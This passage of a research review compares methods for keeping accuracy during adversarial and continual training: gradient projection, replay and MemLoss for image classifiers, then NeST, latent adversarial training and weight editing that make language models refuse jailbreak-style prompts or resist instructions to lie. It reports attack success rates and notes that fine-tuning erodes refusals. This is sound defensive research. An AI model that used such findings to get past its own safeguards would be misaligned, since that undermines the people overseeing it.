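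Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal for old images. Raising w₁ by 0.3 and lowering w₂ by 0.3 leaves the unit's output on those images unchanged, so GPM allows the update, whereas EWC would penalise both changes. But the update makes the unit more sensitive to a small alteration to an image that raises x₁ and not x₂, so DGP forbids it. In this example, keeping both the output and the sensitivity unchanged means that neither weight can change, which is why extra protection can make new tasks harder to learn.

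Enforcing the conditions exactly would stop most layers from learning, so DGP protects only the main directions. After each task, it extracts these with a standard matrix factorisation and stores them as the columns of a matrix P. During later tasks, it replaces each weight gradient g with g − gPPᵀ, which removes the part of g along the stored directions. To save computation, it protects the sum of the responses over all pixels rather than the response at each pixel, so opposite changes at different pixels can cancel out.

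Freezing the first layer after the first task would have kept its response fixed, but Ru and colleagues found that this seriously reduced the network's ability to learn later tasks. They instead gave each task its own first layer and, on the photographic datasets, its own final layer. Using the network therefore requires knowing which task an image belongs to.

Most experiments used a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as the defence, rather than training on attacked images. The table shows average accuracy over ten tasks at the end of training. Permuted MNIST consists of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. GEM is a replay method that uses stored examples to correct each gradient step.

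| Method | Permuted MNIST: clean | Permuted MNIST: AutoAttack | Split CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| EWC | 84.9% | 39.4% | 12.6% |
| GEM | 96.4% | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| GPM | 97.2% | 70.4% | 34.4% |
| DGP | 97.6% | 81.6% | 36.6% |

On the digits, GEM kept almost all its clean accuracy but lost nearly all its robustness. It had seemed robust under PGD, with 75.5% accuracy, and again only AutoAttack revealed the failure.

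Ru and colleagues conclude that simply combining a defence with a standard continual-learning method can make the two conflict. For example, EWC and the gradient penalty each add a term to the loss, and these terms can pull the weights in different directions. They observe that many of the combined methods did little better than no protection. However, EWC's clean accuracy on the digits was 48 points higher than with no protection. Running each continual-learning method without the defence would show how much the combination hurts performance.

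Clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, which divides the dataset into ten tasks of ten classes, is harder to interpret. Ru and colleagues report 53.7% for GPM and 48.0% for DGP, and attribute the difference to DGP's extra restrictions. But their table shows all eight methods with higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images, and DGP's FGSM figure is 67.2%. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 19 points, so the two columns may be swapped. If they are, DGP had the highest clean accuracy of the eight methods.

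The AutoAttack limit on these photographs was also only 2/255. Under attacks of the usual strength, every method lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks.

### Reusing attacks from the previous pass

As Wang and Ding found, a network can also forget earlier attacks while it trains on a single dataset with a single type of attack. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, address this by saving the attacked version of each image from the previous pass and adding a term to the loss:

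$$\beta'\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x'')\big)$$

Here x'' is the saved image, f gives the network's class probabilities and p_y is the probability of the correct class. The factor in the right-hand bracket concentrates training on attacks the network no longer handles. It is 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.8 when that probability is only 20%. The method stores one altered copy of every training image. Storing copies from more than one earlier pass worked less well.

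Mahdi and colleagues added this term to TRADES and to HAT, a method that tries to avoid unnecessarily wide margins between classes. The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18-type networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.85 / 48.84 | 54.26 / 21.98 | 90.49 / 49.65 |
| TRADES + MemLoss | 83.08 / 49.79 | 56.81 / 24.24 | 90.10 / 51.58 |
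| HAT | 84.35 / 47.41 | 55.99 / 21.74 | 91.79 / 51.13 |
| HAT + MemLoss | 85.51 / 49.24 | 59.84 / 22.76 | 91.40 / 51.71 |

Robustness rose in all six comparisons. Clean accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fell by 0.4 points on SVHN. Some of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from a lower weight on current attacks, which Mahdi and colleagues cut from 3.5 to 2 when they added MemLoss to HAT. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, that weight stayed at 5 and clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. They also varied the weight for TRADES with and without MemLoss, and training with MemLoss gave more robustness at similar clean accuracy. This is better evidence than a single pair of results because it shows that MemLoss did more than trade clean accuracy against robustness.

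Clean accuracy seems to depend on how a method uses old attacks, since adding replay of earlier attacked images to TRADES lowered it in Wang and Ding's experiments.

### Restricting weights compared with replaying data

These methods differ in what they have to store and in what they hold fixed.

| Approach | What it stores | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and an importance score for each | The values of important weights |
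| Gradient projection (GPM, DGP) | A set of directions for each layer | Signals from old images and, in DGP, their response to small changes |
| Output matching (AIR) | A copy of the earlier network | Its answers on whatever images are available |
| Replay | Old images, or the code to recreate old attacks | Performance on the old data itself |

*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) compared several of these approaches on CIFAR-10, adding two classes at a time with an attack limit of 8/255. Plain adversarial training ended with 18.98% clean accuracy. The last two classes make up 20% of the test images, so the network had forgotten practically everything else. EWC ended with 18.08% clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.27% to 8.16%. Storing 2,000 old images and mixing them into plain adversarial training raised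 clean accuracy to 52.73% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 23.86%.

Simple output matching did no better than plain training, at 18.98%. The ordinary classification loss lowers the scores of old classes, especially on attacked images, while the matching term is meant to preserve them. Cho and colleagues' method, FLAIR, leaves the old classes out of the loss for new labels and also matches the difference between the old network's outputs on clean and attacked images. DGP protects much the same property by restricting weights instead. Without stored images, FLAIR reached 43.64% clean accuracy and 17.02% under AutoAttack. With 2,000 stored images, it reached 63.81% and 27.65%.

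Replay also did well when the attacks changed and the classes stayed the same. In *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on a sequence of attacks on CIFAR-10, which left it with 60.52% clean accuracy. Their full method, which combines replay with output matching, raised this to 81.92%. When they tested the parts separately, output matching alone gave 80.22%, replay alone 81.97% and both together 82.92%, so either one was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. The robustness results are less informative because the attackers had no direct access to the network.

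For clean accuracy, the evidence favours replay over penalties on individual weights. EWC helped a great deal on shuffled digits, but its results on photographs are mixed. When Zhou and Hua trained on PGD attacks after clean images, EWC lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 7.9 points on CIFAR-100. Gradient projection did much better than EWC, though mainly on separate tasks and against weak attacks.

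Part of replay's advantage comes from the clean images. Wang, Ye and colleagues fill their store of 1,000 images from the clean training set before the first attack, so later stages can replay clean images. Ordinary adversarial training on one dataset can use every clean image this way, so a method that protects weights has to compete with training on those images.

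## Sparse updates in language models

A language model has a wider range of abilities to lose than an image classifier. Developers want it to keep answering questions on many subjects while it learns to refuse harmful requests, including ones worded to get past its safeguards. Researchers usually measure its resistance to hostile prompts by the attack success rate, the share of those prompts that get a harmful answer. No single measure corresponds to clean accuracy, so they use tests of general ability, such as the multiple-choice academic questions in MMLU, and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

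Few studies of sparse updates in language models use adversarial training as it is done for images. One group trains text classifiers on altered internal signals. The NeST method trains only on plainly worded harmful requests, and another method edits weights without training. The studies that measure forgetting most directly only teach the model new facts or tasks.

### Adversarial training with almost everything frozen

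According to *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), adversarial training is harder for language models because the range of possible inputs is vast and diverse, and because the model generates its output one token at a time. Latent adversarial training avoids searching through possible texts by altering the model's internal activations, which are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

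He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, used this approach with language models that classify text. The loss includes both the clean text and the worst permitted change to the signals. They froze the original model and trained only a small correction to the signals h at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

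R selects a few directions in h, and W and b set new values along them. The rest of h is unchanged. The correction has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate on film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative.

| Model | No defence | All weights trained | Small correction trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% / 97% | 95% / 2% | 98% / 15% |
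| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% / 99% | 95% / 10% | 98% / 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% / 97% | 96% / 14% | 94% / 33% |

With the small correction, clean accuracy was three points higher on the two larger models and two points lower on the smallest. But the attack succeeded more often against models trained this way, by 13 to 19 points across all three. Some of that gap arises because He and colleagues took a shortcut and computed the training attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. Without the shortcut, attack success on Pythia was 26%.

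Training all the weights doesn't always reduce clean accuracy either. R2D2, a full-parameter method that reuses and refreshes earlier attacks, reached 100% clean accuracy on Pythia with 19% attack success. It did better than the small correction on both measures but needed about eight times as much computation per step.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) combines adversarial training with LoRA for chat models. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, which is much like replay, so any ability the model retains can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

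### NeST: one shared update for each group of neurons

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, look for the neurons that respond to harmful requests and train only those. The method has four steps:

1. It runs harmful and harmless prompts through the frozen model and records each feed-forward neuron's strongest response to each prompt.
2. In each layer, it fits a simple linear classifier that predicts from these responses whether a prompt is harmful. It selects neurons with unusually large positive weights in this classifier, by default more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.
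3. It groups selected neurons that respond to similar prompts.
4. It trains one update per group and freezes everything else.

If W holds one column of weights for each neuron, a selected neuron i in group c(i) gets the new column

$$W'_{:,i} = W_{:,i} + U_{:,c(i)}$$

Suppose two neurons in a group have weights (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), and training produces the shared update (0.1, −0.1). Their weights become (0.6, −0.3) and (0.2, 0.3). Both sets of weights change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

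The training set contains 20,000 examples. Half pair direct harmful requests with refusals, and half pair harmless requests with helpful answers. Only the test prompts are disguised. The table shows averages over ten text models.

| | Original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | NeST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | – | 7.6 billion | 4.1 million | 0.4 million |
| Attack success, main test | 44.5% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
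| Attack success, second set of prompts | 38.7% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Attack success, main test with another judge | 17.0% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

NeST comes close to full fine-tuning while training about 0.005% as many parameters. The comparison with LoRA is less informative, because Behrouzi and colleagues gave LoRA the lowest possible rank, 1, to keep its size close to NeST's. An earlier neuron-selection method, SN-Tune, had a 50.4% attack success rate on the main test, higher than that of the original models, so selecting neurons isn't enough by itself.

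General ability fell somewhat with NeST. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics problems, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The results show that a tiny update can teach refusal, but Behrouzi and colleagues don't report these scores for full fine-tuning or LoRA, so they don't show whether a tiny update preserves more ability than a large one.

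The NeST models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but the paper again gives no figure for the other methods. The test was also fairly easy, because the prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. A harder test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

Loosening the restrictions lowered attack success from 1.1% to 0.3% when each selected neuron got its own update, and to 0.5% when more neurons were selected. Behrouzi and colleagues didn't measure how either change affected general ability, and they didn't test an equally large random set of neurons. *SafeNexus* (2026) similarly confines LoRA updates to safety-related neurons, in models that handle text, images and sound, and reports no substantial loss of usefulness.

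Fine-tuning can make a model forget how to refuse. In experiments by Behrouzi and colleagues, fine-tuning for purposes such as medicine, finance and other languages had raised average attack success from 44.5% to 53.8%. Training the neuron groups found in the original models lowered it to 0.8%. The paper doesn't report whether the models kept their new specialist skills, which the frozen weights would have to protect.

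### Editing selected weights without training

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, choose individual weights by comparing the model's activity under two kinds of instruction. To make a model resist orders to lie, they ask the same 25 questions with an instruction to answer falsely and with an instruction to answer truthfully. The weight that connects input j to output i gets the score

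$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\left(v\,\bar n^F_j - (1-v)\,\bar n^T_j\right), \qquad v = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The two n terms are the average strengths of input j under the false-answer and truthful-answer instructions. With r = 0.37, v is 0.27, and the score is positive only if the input is more than about 2.7 times as strong under the false-answer instruction as under the truthful-answer one. For example, a weight of 0.5 scores 0.62 if the strengths are 10 and 2, but −0.48 if they are 10 and 5.

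The method multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by 1 + α. An α of −0.5 halves them, and an α of −1 sets them to zero. Fewer than 1% of the weights have positive scores, so most of the edited weights have zero or negative scores. Editing only the weights with positive scores worked just as well.

The honesty edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of honest answers from 31.0% to 87.7% on a test that tells the model to deceive, and the share also rose for all four other models. A separate edit lowered the rate of sexist answers to prompts requesting them from 57.9% to 24.3% on average. Both edits have narrower targets than harmful requests in general, and the honesty edit often makes the model correct a falsehood rather than refuse.

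The choice of weights clearly mattered. Deleting random weights of similar size changed the rate of lying by only 0.3 points. But editing so few weights didn't keep ordinary performance intact:

- MMLU accuracy fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. An instruction to be honest, which changes no weights, cost 1.3 points on average.
- Success at following formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points on average and by up to 12.0.
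- Compliance with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play and the like fell by 8 to 29 points on four models.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues then compared the methods at a similar loss of general ability. They reselected each method's settings, allowing only those that kept MMLU accuracy on validation questions within two points of the original model's. The edit still scored 7.7 points higher than the best alternative on the main honesty test. They didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning.

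### Storing new facts in a few memory slots

The strongest evidence that sparse updates can prevent forgetting comes from models with an added memory. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each piece of text, the model finds the keys that best match its internal representation of the text and uses a weighted sum of their values. It does four separate lookups, each reading 32 slots, so different texts can use largely different parameters.

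Training every slot that a new fact reads still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}$$

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches of general text, and |B_i| is the number of those that read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot with 5% of the current reads scores 0 if every background batch also reads it, while a slot with 2% of the current reads scores 0.09 if only nine background batches read it. Training changes the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

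This rule avoids parameters that the old knowledge uses, whereas SAFT's selection looks only at gradients on attacked images.

After the model learned 1,000 facts one at a time, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% of its starting value with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For the model without a memory, it started at about 0.14, judging by runs whose learning rates were too low to change it, so an 89% fall would leave about 0.015.

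Fully fine-tuning the model led to much worse forgetting even with the memory table in place, so the table alone doesn't explain the result. Training all the slots that each batch read, or choosing slots without the background comparison, also caused more forgetting at a similar level of learning.

The optimiser also contributed to the difference in forgetting. The sparse runs used plain gradient descent, while the others used AdamW, which adds momentum, weight decay and a separate step size for each weight. Lin and colleagues report that sparse updates caused less forgetting even when every method used AdamW. Plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further for sparse updates, but for the other methods it reduced both forgetting and learning.

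### Comparing forgetting at equal learning

Low forgetting counts in a method's favor only if the model has also learned the new task, since a model left unchanged would forget nothing. Suppose one method gains ten points on a new task and loses eight on other tasks, while another gains two and loses one. The second forgets less overall, but the first might have lost only half a point when it had gained two. A fair test would compare the methods at the same gain, or vary their settings and plot learning against forgetting.

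Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate, the rank of LoRA and the number of trainable slots. Sparse updates gave the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for a similar principle when the ability at risk is safety.

A later reimplementation by Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, is less conclusive. They added memory tables to an already trained model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. They measured forgetting with trivia questions and with perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

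| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse updates | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Sparse updates with trainable memory strength | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

With sparse updates, the model forgot almost nothing but gained only 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. When the model could also adjust how strongly the memory affected its output, it gained 3.4 points and lost 3.3 on trivia, so forgetting increased with learning even among the sparse methods. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much the LoRA model had forgotten when it had gained 2.5 points, so it is unclear whether sparse updates cause less forgetting for the same gain.

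When Gupta and colleagues replaced the original feed-forward layers with the memory instead of adding it alongside them, trivia accuracy fell by five to eight points and the exam gain was only about one point.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite imbalance. The fully fine-tuned model learned less than the sparsely updated one in the same number of steps, yet still got worse at mathematics. This seems to favor sparse updates, though the full-parameter run may simply have had poor settings.

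Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, train only some of a model's attention heads, the units that move information between parts of a text. They choose the heads by briefly training a copy of the model on 100 examples and taking the 10% whose weights change most by their measure. Training on ordinary conversations lowered MMLU accuracy from 74.23% to 67.45% with this method, 63.12% with LoRA and 56.34% with full fine-tuning.

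Chen and colleagues don't report how well each model learned from the conversations, so the comparison doesn't control for learning. Their other experiments make it unlikely that training only the selected heads led to much less learning. On mathematics, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions, this method averaged 56.2 points, compared with 54.7 for full fine-tuning and 46.6 for training randomly chosen heads, but they didn't measure forgetting in those experiments. Full fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also lowered the MMLU score by 18 points, which is large enough to suggest that the learning rate was too high.

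### How these tasks differ from making an image classifier robust

Sparse memory updates work because new facts and old knowledge can use different slots. In adversarial training, by contrast, an attacked photograph of a cat is almost identical to the clean one, and an ordinary image network processes both with the same weights. Selecting only parameters used by the new data but not by the old would therefore leave few to train.

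The goals also conflict less in language models than in image classifiers. A language model doesn't have to get worse at history to learn medicine, or worse at mathematics to refuse harmful requests. But a robust image classifier has to give up fragile patterns that help on clean photographs, so the results on teaching language models new facts probably overstate how well sparse updates can preserve clean accuracy.

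Robustness is also harder to measure in language models than in image models. An image attacker must stay within a limit such as 8/255, but a hostile prompt can take almost any form. He and colleagues limited changes to the model's internal signals, but this doesn't limit the text a person might type. Attack success rates therefore depend on the chosen prompts and on the model that judges the answers. In Behrouzi and colleagues' tests, changing the judge alone lowered the attack success rate against the original models from 44.5% to 17.0%.
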